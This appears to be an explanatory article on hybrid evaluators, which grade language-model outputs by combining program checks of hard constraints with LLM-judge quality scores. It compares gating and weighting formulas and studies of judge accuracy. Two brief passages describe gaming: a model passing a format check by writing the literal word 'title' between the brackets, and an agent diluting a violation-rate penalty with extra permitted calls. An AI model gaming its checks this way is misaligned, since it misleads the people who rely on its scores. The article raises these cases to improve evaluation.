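# Hybrid evaluators: rule-based checks of hard constraints combined with language-model judgement of quality

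## What a hybrid evaluator is

A hybrid evaluator is software that grades a language model's output in two ways. Ordinary programs check the requirements they can verify, such as a word limit, a file format, a budget or passing a set of software tests. A language model grades the rest, which is mostly the quality of the output. Developers use hybrid evaluators to pick the best of several drafts, to score models on benchmarks, and to supply the reward when they train a model by trial and error.

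A simpler alternative is to have a language model grade the response against the whole request, but this can fail on basic checks such as counting. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a request for a college recommendation in which the letter p had to appear at least 15 times. One response contained 16 and the other 13. A small grading model that only read the responses chose the one with 13 in all six comparisons, and in one of them its output stated that only this response met the requirement. A grading model that could run a short counting program chose correctly in all six runs. Larger models may count better than the small one did, but a short program is enough for this check.

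Programs also miss some failures. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a blog title inside double angle brackets. The program looks for the brackets, so a model can pass the check by putting the literal word "title" between them, without writing a title.

### The terms

A *hard constraint* is an explicit requirement that makes an output unacceptable if violated, however good the output is otherwise. A *soft quality* is a property that an output can have more or less of, such as clarity, appropriate tone or fit to a preference.

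A *deterministic check* is a program that always returns the same verdict for the same output. That verdict can still be wrong, for example if a word counter has a bug. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted or trained to grade another system's output.

A *gate* is a check that either removes a candidate that fails it or scores that candidate below every candidate that passes. A candidate that passes every gate is a *survivor*.

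### One request, start to finish

Suppose a shop wants a product description for a stoneware mug. The description must be at most 50 words long and state the price, $24, and it should sound warm. A model writes four drafts, and the evaluator has to return one.

The parsing step first puts the request in a form that programs can use. In *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, the checking program handles a request for at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words by receiving the names of two checks and their settings: 3 for the bullets, and 100 with the relation "less than" for the words. The mug request would become a word count with a limit of 50 and a search for the price, leaving warmth for the judge. Either a person or a model may write the checks in advance. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, had a language model write the code for length,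 format and keyword checks, then reviewed it by hand and found almost no errors.

Then the checks run, and each returns true or false. The results depend on small decisions, such as whether "hand-thrown" counts as one word or two. A literal search for "$24" would miss "twenty-four dollars" and accept "$240". It also matters which text the program examines, because models often open with a line such as "Sure, here it is:". Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* by using two scores. Their strict score tests the response as it stands. Their loose score also tests versions that leave out any combination of the first line, the last line and the asterisks that mark bold text, and it passes the response if any version passes. They warn that the loose score can be too generous. For example, a 58-word description passes a 50-word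 limit once the program deletes its ten-word opening line.

Elimination follows. In the two-stage design that Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, set out, a failed hard check removes the candidate from the pool regardless of its other scores. Only then does quality count. For the mug, with invented figures, the result might be this:

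| Draft | Words | States $24 | Gates | Warmth, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | yes | passes | 40 |
| B | 63 | yes | fails | not scored |
| C | 47 | no | fails | not scored |
| D | 49 | yes | passes | 75 |

The evaluator returns draft D. A language model judging alone might have chosen draft B, which may be the most charming of the four, but draft B exceeds the 50 words that fit on the shop's label.

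*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a judge can score answers, by grading each one individually or by comparing them in pairs. Individual grading takes fewer judgements but can miss a slight difference between two good answers, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. The judge can also work from only part of the request. In the tests in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Meta and New York University, 2024), the judge receives the original instruction without the word limit, because a program has already checked the length.

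If all four drafts had failed, Ramesh and Huang's method would abstain and return none of them. A shop that must print something tonight may prefer the least bad draft, which is a decision about the product, not about evaluation.

Some hybrids still score outputs that break a hard rule instead of rejecting them. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system that builds simulated work tasks for AI agents, takes a weighted combination of code checks and a model's assessments, and caps the score of any attempt that breaks a "red-line" rule. Such a cap works as a gate only if it is below the lowest score a compliant attempt can get. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, recommends running the deterministic checks first and keeping their results separate from the judge's score, because this makes failures easier to diagnose. For example, a shop that sees only an overall grade of 60 cannot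 tell whether its drafts are too long or too cold in tone.

### Binding is one thing, checkable another

A requirement can be strict even if a program can't check it, although much of the literature treats everything a program can't check as a matter of taste. In VERIF, "hard" constraints are those that simple rules can verify, such as length, and "soft" constraints are those that require an understanding of meaning, such as style. VERIF's judge still returns a yes or a no on the soft constraints, because a response either meets them or doesn't, so "soft" describes only how they are checked.

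Two separate questions are in play. Does a violation make the output unacceptable? And can a program detect the violation? Liu and Wang keep them apart. They label each criterion as a hard rule or as a "principle", their word for a soft quality, and state that the label is independent of how anyone checks it. Whatever the label, they count a criterion as mechanical if a program could compute the answer from the text of the response alone. That gives four combinations:

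| | A program can check it | It takes reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | At most 50 words; the price appears; the code passes its tests | The Spanish is formal; the places recommended are outdoors |
| **Not binding** | "Around 40 words, if you can"; how far a robot arm stays from a fragile object | The tone is warm; the explanation is clear |

The natural gates come from the upper left cell, and the judge ordinarily handles the lower right cell. Most problems arise in the other two cells.

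The instruction "write entirely in formal Spanish" is clearly binding, but a program can readily check only half of it. The response language is among the 25 instruction types that Zhou and colleagues verify by program. Formality is harder to check. Spanish speakers usually drop the subject pronoun, so a search for *tú* and *usted* finds little. The difference lies in the verb endings, and the formal ones are the same as those for "he" and "she". Formality also depends on word choice, so a person or a model has to read the text. Ordinary requests often include such requirements. One of Liu and Wang's worked examples asks for free outdoor places to go rollerblading in Fort Worth, Texas. Their hard rules for this request require the places to be in Fort Worth, outdoors, free and suitable for skating, and counting words cannot check any of these.

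Published designs differ in how they handle a hard requirement that can only be checked by reading the text. Ramesh and Huang use model scores only in the quality stage, so a model's opinion never eliminates a candidate. They do this partly because audits have found LLM judges sensitive to the order and format of what they read. As a result, when the requirement is formal Spanish, an informal Spanish text can still win if it is good enough in other respects. Liu and Wang let the judge decide a hard rule by reading and score it 0 or 1, with 0 where the evidence is insufficient. Guo and colleagues require a pass on every script and every criterion that a model assesses, including style and coherence, so one mistaken "no" from the judge rejects a good answer. Which policy is better depends on how often the judge gets that particular yes-or-no question wrong, and nobody can work that out from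 the design alone. It often helps to split the requirement, so that a program rejects texts in the wrong language and the judge decides only whether the text is formal.

Some criteria can be checked by a program but are not binding. It is better to feed the program's measurement of these into the quality score than to make it a pass-or-fail check, which is an easy mistake. If the shop had written "ideally about 40 words", a strict check at 40 would discard a fine description of 43. Ramesh and Huang make this distinction for robot plans. They reject any plan with a collision, but they score the arm's distance from an obstacle on a sliding scale, from near 1 when the margin is comfortable to near 0 as it closes, even though a simulator measures that distance just as exactly. The quality stage of a hybrid can therefore include program measurements as well as the language model's judgement.

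The wording of a request is the main evidence of what is binding. Liu and Wang let their criterion-writing model create hard rules from "must", "only", "exactly", "do not" and explicit numerical limits, but not from "maybe", "optionally" or "consider", or from importance alone. In one of their examples, a user asks for a prompt about buying a car and adds that it should "maybe" dispel some common myths, and the finished list does not mention myths. This is a sensible convention, but people write "should" when they mean "must", and how binding the mug's "at most 50 words" is depends on how small the label is.

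### Where the design came from

The two halves of a hybrid evaluator appeared separately in 2023. In June, Zheng and colleagues studied LLM judges for open-ended chat, which has no reference answer. They wrote that a rule-based program to grade such chat would be extremely hard to devise. Their strongest judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They also documented faults, including a tendency to favour an answer for its position or length. They used the word "hybrid" in a different sense, for running preference benchmarks alongside older capability benchmarks.

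In November 2023, Zhou and colleagues at Google released IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a simple deterministic program can verify. They left out instructions with unclear standards, such as "write with a funny tone". IFEval can check whether a response has three paragraphs and no commas, but not whether it is worth reading.

Two papers from 2024 combined rules with model judgement. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, from June, used the word limit as a gate. A response over the limit automatically lost to a baseline that always fit, and an LLM judge compared the remaining responses with the baseline. A GPT-4 Turbo model from that spring exceeded its limits almost half the time. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024), from July, broke each instruction into yes-or-no questions and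 sent each question to either a rule or a model. It used both because in early trials the models handled open-ended questions well but did badly at counting and keyword checks, where rules did well. The paper lists an earlier benchmark, FollowBench, as also using both methods. The models in those trials are several generations old, so their failures at counting don't show how well a current judge counts.

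### Two designs that run the other way

Some systems combine the same parts in a different order and are easy to confuse with the design above. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, gives names to two of them.

In "Model as Sensor", a model interprets the input and fixed rules determine the result. An evaluator built this way uses a model to resolve an ambiguity, then a program to compute the score. In *BADGER* (Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model matches the column names of two tables before a program compares the tables cell by cell. The model doesn't score quality, but a wrong match would still make the score unreliable.

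In "Division by Competence", the rules decide what they can and the model judges the rest. Ramesh and Huang cite a training method of this type, Reasoning Arena, which uses an LLM judge only where its rule-based checker gives no signal. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *From Accuracy to Robustness* to grade answers to mathematics problems. Their rules ran first, and a model then checked only the answers that the rules had marked wrong, because rules tend to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours".

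Huang and colleagues' design differs considerably from the mug example, where rejected drafts never reach the judge, so a program's mistaken rejection is final. Their design sends the judge only the rejected answers. The judge can then accept a correct answer that was wrongly rejected, but it can also let a wrong one through.

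## Ways to combine pass/fail checks with a judge's score

In the mug example, the evaluator removed the drafts that failed a check and returned the warmest of the rest. Many published evaluators instead combine the check results and the judge's score into a single number. Two evaluators with the same checks and judge can return different candidates if they use different formulas.

In an invented example, a request has two hard constraints. Candidate A meets one of them and gets 0.95 out of 1 from the judge, while candidate B meets both and gets 0.40. R is the fraction of hard constraints a candidate meets, so it is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, and J is the judge's score.

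### Elimination, then ranking

Elimination keeps only the candidates that pass the rule-based checks (R = 1) and ranks them by the judge's score, J. A is eliminated, so B wins, and B would still win with a J of 0.01.

The ranking stage can itself combine several scores. Ramesh and Huang scale each quality to a number p between 0 and 1, give it a weight w, and add up the logarithms:

S = Σ w · log p

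Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the scores, so this formula heavily penalizes a candidate with one very weak quality. Suppose one surviving candidate scores 0.9 for clarity and 0.1 for tone, while another scores 0.5 for both. A plain average ties them at 0.5. With equal weights, the products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the balanced candidate wins. As any one p approaches zero, S falls without limit.

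Their full formula has a second term for safety margins, which they describe as a penalty that grows as a plan gets closer to a violation. As printed, the formula subtracts a logarithm that is already negative, which would reward plans for being close to a violation. The description only makes sense with a plus sign. A language model picks the weights for each task within ranges the designers set by hand. In their tests, reweighting rarely changed which plan won.

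### Weighted sums

The most familiar way to get one number is a weighted sum:

S = λ · R + (1 − λ) · J

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to grade AI assistants that operate a simulated Android phone. It sets λ to 1 for tasks that programs can grade completely and to 0 for tasks that only a judge can grade. Some tasks fall in between, such as ordering lunch for a user whose tastes the assistant must work out. A program can check that the order exists and has the right recipient, while the judge scores how well the meal suits the user.

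Their explanation of how they set λ for these mixed tasks contradicts itself. They write that λ is proportional to the share of requirements that depend on the user's preferences, and also that more such requirements give the judge more weight. But in the formula, a larger λ gives the judge less weight. They presumably meant the second statement.

The weighted sum is 0.95 − 0.45λ for candidate A and 0.40 + 0.60λ for candidate B. A scores higher when λ is below 0.55/1.05, or about 0.52. A plain average (λ = 0.5) therefore picks A, by 0.725 to 0.70.

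It is possible to work out how large λ must be before the sum acts as a gate. With n hard constraints, missing one costs a candidate λ/n. The most that the judge can give back is 1 − λ, the difference between a perfect score and zero. No judge's score can make up for a missed constraint once λ/n is greater than 1 − λ, which means

λ > n/(n + 1)

The threshold for λ is 0.67 with two constraints and 0.91 with ten. A developer who chooses λ = 0.8 after testing with two or three constraints therefore loses the gate when users send requests with ten. Setting R to 1 if the candidate meets every constraint and 0 otherwise avoids this problem, because any λ above 0.5 then works as a gate, however many constraints there are.

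### Products and shrinking multipliers

Multiplying the two scores also ranks A above B, even though A broke a constraint. A's product is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and B's is 1 × 0.40 = 0.40. Multiplying seems stricter than adding because a zero in either score makes the overall score zero, but the pass fraction is rarely zero.

With all-or-nothing checks, A's product falls to zero and B wins. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of product as the reward for training a judge model. The first factor is 1 if the judge picks the answer that the human label favours and 0 if it picks the other. The second, between 0 and 1, is another model's score for how well the judge's stated reasons match a reference list. A wrong verdict always earns zero, but so does a right verdict with no matching reasons, so the product separates passes from failures only when the quality score is above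 zero. It also gives every failure a zero, so it can't distinguish a near miss from a severe failure.

A steeper multiplier punishes partial failure more. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, grades AI agents that answer questions from company records. An agent commits a violation if, for instance, it opens a file that the employee in the question had no permission to see. If v is the share of the agent's tool calls that are violations, its score is

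S = (weighted score for the answer and the search) × (1 − v)²

The multiplier is 0.56 when a quarter of the calls are violations, 0.25 when half are, and 0.06 when three quarters are. In one group of test questions, a violation rate of 12.4% cut the average score from 0.468 to 0.359. GroundEval computes every part of the score with programs rather than an LLM judge, but the multiplier would work the same way on a judge's score. If v is the share of hard constraints broken, A scores 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.24, below B's 0.40.

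Flynt calls the multiplier a gate, but a candidate that breaks constraints can still win if its quality is high enough. If A had broken one constraint out of ten, its multiplier would be 0.81 and its score 0.77, nearly twice B's. With a J of 0.95, a candidate can break about a third of its constraints and still beat B. Because the multiplier uses the rate of violations, an agent can also reduce the penalty by making more permitted calls. One forbidden call out of four gives a multiplier of 0.56, while the same call out of twenty gives 0.90, although the violation is just as serious. A plain count of violations would be one in both cases.

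### Score bands and the lexicographic sum

Another approach keeps a single number but reserves separate ranges of it for passes and failures. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, use such bands to grade travel itineraries written by language models. Programs first check the format, which includes whether every hotel and train comes from the supplied list. They then check what the paper calls commonsense, for example that no visit falls outside opening hours. The bands are:

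| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Format failure | −3 |
| Format passes, commonsense failure | 0 |
| Both pass | 2 + w₃ · (general quality) + w₄ · (fit to preferences) |

Neither quality term can be negative, so every itinerary that passes the checks scores at least 2, and every itinerary that fails scores 0 or less. The weights come from travel experts' choices between pairs of itineraries that had both passed, so they reflect the relative importance of the qualities but not the severity of a violation.

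The same weights determine how much the language model's scores count. The model scores two of the seven general qualities, the coverage of famous landmarks and the variety of attractions. For free-form requests, it also scores how well the plan fits what the user asked for. By the published weights, the model's scores account for about a tenth of the quality range for simple requests and over 60% for free-form ones.

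The size of the gap between bands doesn't affect the ranking for a single request, but it matters when scores are averaged over many requests. Suppose one planner always passes and scores 2.4, while another fails the format check on one request in ten but scores 3.2 on the rest. The second planner has the higher average, 2.58, because its higher scores on the requests it passes make up for its failures. An average also doesn't show which bands the individual scores fell in. One untrained model in the paper averages −1.00 on free-form requests, a score that no single itinerary can get.

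Liu and Wang built the strictest of these sums into their grading system, ReVeR. The judge gives each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle a whole number from 0 to 100. Then

S = (number of hard rules met) + (mean principle score) / 101

The principles can add at most 100/101, or about 0.99, while one hard rule adds 1. A response that meets three hard rules but has the worst possible principle scores gets 3, while one that meets two hard rules and has perfect principle scores gets about 2.99. The divisor is 101 because dividing by 100 would let these two responses tie at 3. This kind of scoring is called *lexicographic*, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only between words that share the first.

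The sum is easy to separate into its two parts. In the example of the letter p from the college request, ReVeR gave the two responses 3.10 and 2.00. The whole numbers show that the first response met three hard rules and the second met two, and the decimals show that the judge gave both low scores.

ReVeR's formula is also a weighted sum. Dividing it by its highest possible value gives the formula of the previous section with λ = n/(n + 100/101), which is just above the threshold of n/(n + 1). With two hard rules, λ is 0.669 and the threshold is 0.667. A lexicographic rule and a weighted sum can therefore differ only in the size of a weight, provided the judge's score has a fixed minimum and maximum.

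Unlike elimination, ReVeR ranks responses that break hard rules, so one that meets three of four rules scores above one that meets two. If at least one candidate meets every rule, both methods return the same winner, given the same quality scores. They differ when no candidate passes or when the order of the losers matters, as when Liu and Wang train a model on the best and worst of eight responses. One weakness of counting is that every rule has equal weight. If the model that writes the rules splits one requirement into three, a response that breaks that requirement loses three points instead of one.

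Here are the two candidates' scores under each method. For the bands, A's failure is a commonsense failure, and J replaces the whole quality term.

| Method | A (R = 0.5, J = 0.95) | B (R = 1, J = 0.40) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination, then ranking | out | 0.40 | B |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.70 | A |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | B |
| Pass fraction × judge's score | 0.475 | 0.40 | A |
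| Squared multiplier | 0.24 | 0.40 | B |
| Score bands | 0 | 2.40 | B |
| Lexicographic sum | 1.94 | 2.40 | B |

Some of these results depend on how generously the judge scores. Suppose a harsher judge still rates A as better written but gives the two candidates 0.60 and 0.35. The plain average now picks B, by 0.675 to 0.55, and so does the product, by 0.35 to 0.30. Elimination, score bands and the lexicographic sum pick B with either judge. This is a practical reason to prefer them, because replacing the judge model with a newer one usually changes the spread of scores. Ramesh and Huang convert their scores to a common scale with curves set by hand, and point out that a proper calibration would need labelled data.

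### Compensatory and non-compensatory choice

Decision researchers call a rule *compensatory* if strength on one criterion can make up for failure on another, and *non-compensatory* if it can't. The average and the product of pass fraction and judge's score are compensatory. Elimination is non-compensatory, and so are the bands and the lexicographic sum for hard constraints.

The standard work on compensatory methods is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). In their approach, decision makers state how much of one good thing they would give up for more of another, and an analyst builds a formula that reproduces those trade-offs. Ramesh and Huang take the multiplicative form of their ranking stage from this book. In these terms, λ sets how large a gain in the judge's score makes up for a missed constraint. With two constraints and λ = 0.5, missing one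 constraint lowers the total as much as losing 0.5 on the judge's scale. Anyone who averages the two scores accepts this trade-off, even if they never considered it. A leads B by 0.55 on the judge's scale, so A wins.

Amos Tversky's *Elimination by Aspects* (1972) proposes a theory of how people choose without making such trade-offs. Someone looking for a flat might first drop everything above a certain rent, then everything far from a station, and so on until one is left. In the theory, the order is partly random, but more important aspects are more likely to come early. The method is easy and doesn't require deciding how much of one aspect makup up for less of another. But, as Tversky recognised, the remaining options aren't guaranteed to be better than the ones already dropped. A hybrid evaluator avoids part of this problem because it applies every gate to every candidate, so the order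 of the gates doesn't affect which candidates pass.

A gate can still reject the best description for no good reason. Suppose the shop gets a fifth description of its mug, which states the price, scores 95 for warmth and is 51 words long. A gate with a 50-word limit rejects it and returns draft D, which scored 75, even if the label has room for one more word.

The usual reply is that a requirement like this belongs in the quality stage and should not have been a gate. Ramesh and Huang use only three gates for each type of task. Their sliding scale for the distance d between a robot arm and a fragile object is an S-shaped curve:

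p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − d₀)/s))

Here d₀ is the distance at which the score is 0.5, and s sets how gradually the score changes. With invented values of 5 cm for d₀ and 1 cm for s, a plan that stays 7 cm away scores 0.88 and one that stays 3 cm away scores 0.12. The shop could copy this by setting its gate at the most words that physically fit and lowering the score gradually above 50 words.

This reply is right when the damage grows gradually, but the shop must again decide how much warmth one extra word is worth. When the damage comes all at once, as when an online form refuses the 51st word, a sliding scale would only return descriptions that the shop can't use, so the strict gate is correct however good the rejected draft is.

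### When every candidate fails

Eliminating drafts that fail a check can leave the judge with nothing to rank. Suppose a request has five hard constraints and each draft has an 80% chance of meeting each one, independently. A draft then meets all five about 33% of the time, and in a set of four drafts, every draft fails at least one constraint about 20% of the time.

When Ramesh and Huang's evaluator abstains, the calling software decides whether to retry, use a fallback or ask a person. Retrying helps only if the new drafts are different. In their robot-planning tests, one model produced identical plans on 13 of 15 scenes, and retrying with such a model would mostly return the plan that had just failed.

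Telling the model what went wrong can work better. In a test on 25 programming tasks with eight candidates each, Ramesh and Huang's method abstained on four tasks. When they gave the model a summary of the failed checks and let it revise once, the method abstained on only one. All three repaired programs had been missing an import, the line that loads a code library. That is easy to fix, so the result provides little evidence about harder failures.

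Sometimes candidates fail because the gate itself is wrong. Qu and colleagues tested a planner that translates requests into strict logical conditions. One user wanted a trip around Beijing, with a meeting all day tomorrow and a rest on Thursday. The planner translated this into a requirement to visit attractions named "Meeting" and "Rest", which no itinerary could satisfy. A gate built from the same conditions would reject every candidate. If several rounds of drafts all fail the same check, it is worth rereading the check before generating more.

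Instead of abstaining when every candidate breaks a rule, the evaluator can return the one with the fewest violations, which a lexicographic sum does automatically. This suits a shop that must print a label tonight. But counting violations ignores their size. If the limit is 50 words, a 51-word description and a 200-word one each break one rule, and the judge could prefer the longer one. Measuring how far each draft exceeds the limit would fix this. The software should also mark the result as a failure, because otherwise the shop will assume that the draft fits the label.

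Developers who compare evaluators must decide how to score an abstention. If it counts as zero, the same as a useless answer, abstaining can never improve an evaluator's average. For one of the models in the programming tests, a judge alone did better than the full method. Ramesh and Huang attribute this entirely to the method abstaining on 12% of tasks, while the judge always returned something. If they are right, some programs the gates rejected must have earned credit in the final tests, so the gates were too strict there. However, for a company that runs the chosen program on its own servers, a bad program may do far more harm than no program, and counting both as zero would be misleading.

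Requests where every sample fails can also disappear from the data. To build one training set, Qu and colleagues sampled five itineraries per request, kept the best and dropped any request where all five failed. This left 2,372 of 3,493 requests. The dropped third were presumably the hardest, so the remaining data contains fewer of the examples that would be most useful for training.

### Telling the judge to apply the hard rules first

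A developer can instruct an LLM judge to consider the hard rules before anything else, instead of checking them with programs. This takes almost no work to build. It also covers requirements that no program can check, and the model may sensibly excuse a response that is one word over a 50-word limit. The drawback is that the model both carries out the checks and decides how to combine them.

Qu and colleagues wrote two prompts of this kind to compare with their own method. In one, the model compares two itineraries, with instructions to check the hard constraints first and treat an itinerary with "severe violations" as inferior. The model has to decide what counts as severe. In the other, the model gives a score out of 100. The guidelines put itineraries with conflicts in time or place at 30 to 45, and mediocre ones that a traveller could still follow at 50 to 65. The scores stay within these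 bands only if the model follows the guidelines. The comparison with human experts used only pairs in which both itineraries had already passed the programs' checks, so it can't show whether the prompts keep itineraries that break hard constraints below those that don't.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge a list of hard rules and allows it to use softer principles only when the rules can't separate two responses. The judge checks the rules by reading the responses. In one example, the user asks for a function called int_to_mini_romank. Without the rules, the judge treated the final k as a typo and preferred the response that omitted it. With a rule requiring the exact name, it chose correctly. A test that called the function by name would have settled the matter without a judge. Reading is also a poor way to measure things such as length. A worked example in another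 of the paper's prompts puts a sample answer at about 150 characters, when it has nearly 500. The verdict is still correct because the limit was 100, but it would have been wrong with a limit of 300.

The prompt in RIGHTDIFF is even less like a gate. Under it, the judge must weigh its verdicts on the rules instead of counting them, and treat a bad failure as more important than a narrow one. It considers principles only if the two responses tie on every hard rule. The method is therefore compensatory, since doing well on one hard rule can make up for failing another, even though hard rules are supposed to be binding. Chen and colleagues also have the judge derive its rules from the differences between the two responses, so if both are over the word limit, there may be no rule about length. Because the prompt forbids ties, the judge must name a winner even when both responses are unacceptable.

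A model can also change the method partway through. In Liu and Wang's test with the letter p, the judge that worked by reading called the minimum of 15 a "gatekeeper". When the response with 16 came first, the judge miscounted and eliminated it, passing only the response with 13. When the order was reversed, its output stated that both had failed. It then switched from elimination to ranking the violators and chose the response with 13 as closer to 15, although 16 is closer.

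Part of this is easy to prevent. The judge can return a separate verdict on each rule, and ordinary code can then apply the formula, as in ReVeR. A misread rule still leads to a wrong score, but the code combines the results the same way for every candidate, and a developer can look up which verdict caused the mistake.

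## How well language models check explicit requirements by reading

A hybrid evaluator takes more work to build than an LLM judge alone, because someone has to write the checks and decide how to combine them with the judge's score. The work is worthwhile only if judges often misread requirements that a program could check. Studies have measured how often they do since 2023. Judges did very badly in the early studies and much better in recent ones, but the scores depend heavily on how each study chose its test cases.

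### Word counts and missing letters in 2023

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a collection of pairs of answers in which only one follows the instruction. An extra set of 89 pairs used constraints on words and letters, such as "exactly 23 words" or "not containing the character 'f'". For each pair, they took one answer from a small model and another, usually more polished, from an existing dataset. A program then searched for a constraint that only the small model's answer met. The instruction put the constraint ahead of quality, so the small model's answer was always the right choice.

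GPT-4 was the strongest judge tested. Depending on the prompt, it chose correctly in 40.4% to 55.6% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. ChatGPT chose correctly in only 18.5% to 34.3%. A judge can score that far below chance only if something biases it towards the wrong answer, here presumably that answer's better writing. One prompt made GPT-4 compare each pair in both orders and resolve any contradiction. It then chose the same answer in both orders 96.6% of the time but was right only 47.8% of the time, which suggests consistent preferences that had little to do with the constraint rather than guessing.

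The best prompt had GPT-4 write its own criteria and its own answer before judging. This raised its accuracy from 21.3% to 93.5% on a separate set of base-9 sums, but only from 46.6% to 55.6% on the word and letter constraints. The gain was probably smaller on the constraints because a judge can compare a sum with its own result, but writing its own 23-word answer doesn't help it count the words in someone else's.

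Zeng and colleagues built these pairs to be misleading, and GPT-4 was right more than 90% of the time on LLMBar's ordinary pairs. But a gate is meant to catch misleading answers, such as the charming mug description that runs to 63 words.

### Code and a judge on the same pairs

Before they built VERIF, Peng and colleagues ran a pilot that compared code, a judge and a combination of the two. They used an existing set of 444 pairs, in which one response follows the instruction better than the other. In some pairs the worse response breaks only hard constraints, which here means length, format or keywords. In others it breaks only soft ones, meaning style or content. The judges were two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the better response:

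| Method | Only hard constraints broken | Only soft constraints broken | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen judge alone | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| QwQ judge alone | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code and QwQ judge | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

No single weighted average of the first two columns gives all four overall figures, so the last column presumably also includes pairs in which the worse response broke both kinds of constraint.

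Most of these scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because of ties. A method that checks each response separately can't choose between two responses that get the same result. Peng and colleagues don't explain how they scored ties, but the 13.2% for code suggests that they counted them as wrong. Code that checks length, format and keywords can't detect a difference in style, so it should tie on most of the soft pairs, and breaking those ties at random would have put its score near 50%. If ties counted as wrong, the QwQ judge may have scored 31.5% because it often passed both responses, rather than because it preferred the worse one two times out of three.

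The differences between the methods are therefore more informative than the scores. Adding code to the QwQ judge raised its overall accuracy by about 21 points. Its score on soft constraints didn't change, so the gain came from pairs that involved hard constraints. The judge did particularly badly on keywords and length.

Perfect code would separate every correctly labelled pair in the first column, so 60.6% is also a poor result for the code. Some of the generated programs or some of the labels must have been wrong. The labels came from GPT-4o, not people, and checking programs do make mistakes. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), only 10 of 30 checking programs had no discrepancies.

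### Counting is harder than spotting

*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured automatic evaluators against three expert annotators on 1,000 constraints. It reported agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper's own pipeline used scripts for the first three rows below and a judge for the last.

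| Type of constraint | Model grading its own output | Single LLM judge | Their pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Formatting | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Keywords | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Meaning | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The single judge was fairly good at checking for keywords but poor at checking length, which requires keeping track of every word rather than finding one. Language models also process text in fragments that don't line up with words or letters, which makes counting harder.

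The judge passed 18.6% of the texts that broke their length limit. It was wrong about 28.8% of the length constraints overall, so it must have failed more than 28.8% of the texts that met their limit, and would have discarded those acceptable drafts if used as a gate.

The scripts' score of 1.00 on length is much less informative than the judge's 0.48. To check whether a text has fewer than 200 words, an annotator has to count them by more or less the same rule as the script, so the two are almost bound to agree. Their agreement shows that the script has no serious bugs, but not that anyone would mind a text slightly over the limit.

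The improvement on meaning, from 0.72 to 0.85, involved no scripts. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to keeping the judge separate from the writer, so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded GPT-4o's outputs and vice versa. This explanation is doubtful, because they describe their single judge as a distinct model too, and it reached only 0.74. If that description is right, separation accounts for 0.02 of the 0.13, and the rest has some other cause. Either way, the gain is relevant to choosing a judge but doesn't strengthen the case for scripts. The models are also old by now.

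### Violations that judges pass

Tests of more recent judges repeatedly find the same kind of error, in which the judge passes something it should fail. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 judges on 842 instructions, mostly against human labels. They calculated two F1 scores for each judge, one for constraints that responses had violated and one for constraints they had met. The violation score is high only if the judge catches most violations and most of what it flags is a real violation.

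| Judge | F1 on violated constraints | F1 on met constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.251 | 0.840 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.455 | 0.865 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 | 0.887 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.909 |
| People | 0.744 | 0.923 |

The first two judges come from Peng and colleagues' pilot. Gemini 3 Pro closes more than three quarters of the gap between QwQ-32B and people on violations, so a stronger judge can do much better than the pilot's figures suggest. The second column hardly varies, so weak and strong judges differ mainly in how well they find violations, which is a gate's only purpose.

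*IF-RewardBench* also complicates the argument for hybrids. Its judges did worse on constraints on style and situation than on objective ones, whereas both judges in the pilot did worse on hard constraints. The two studies score judges differently, and people may also disagree more about style, which would lower any judge's measured accuracy. Still, the requirements a program can check no longer seem to be the ones judges do worst on.

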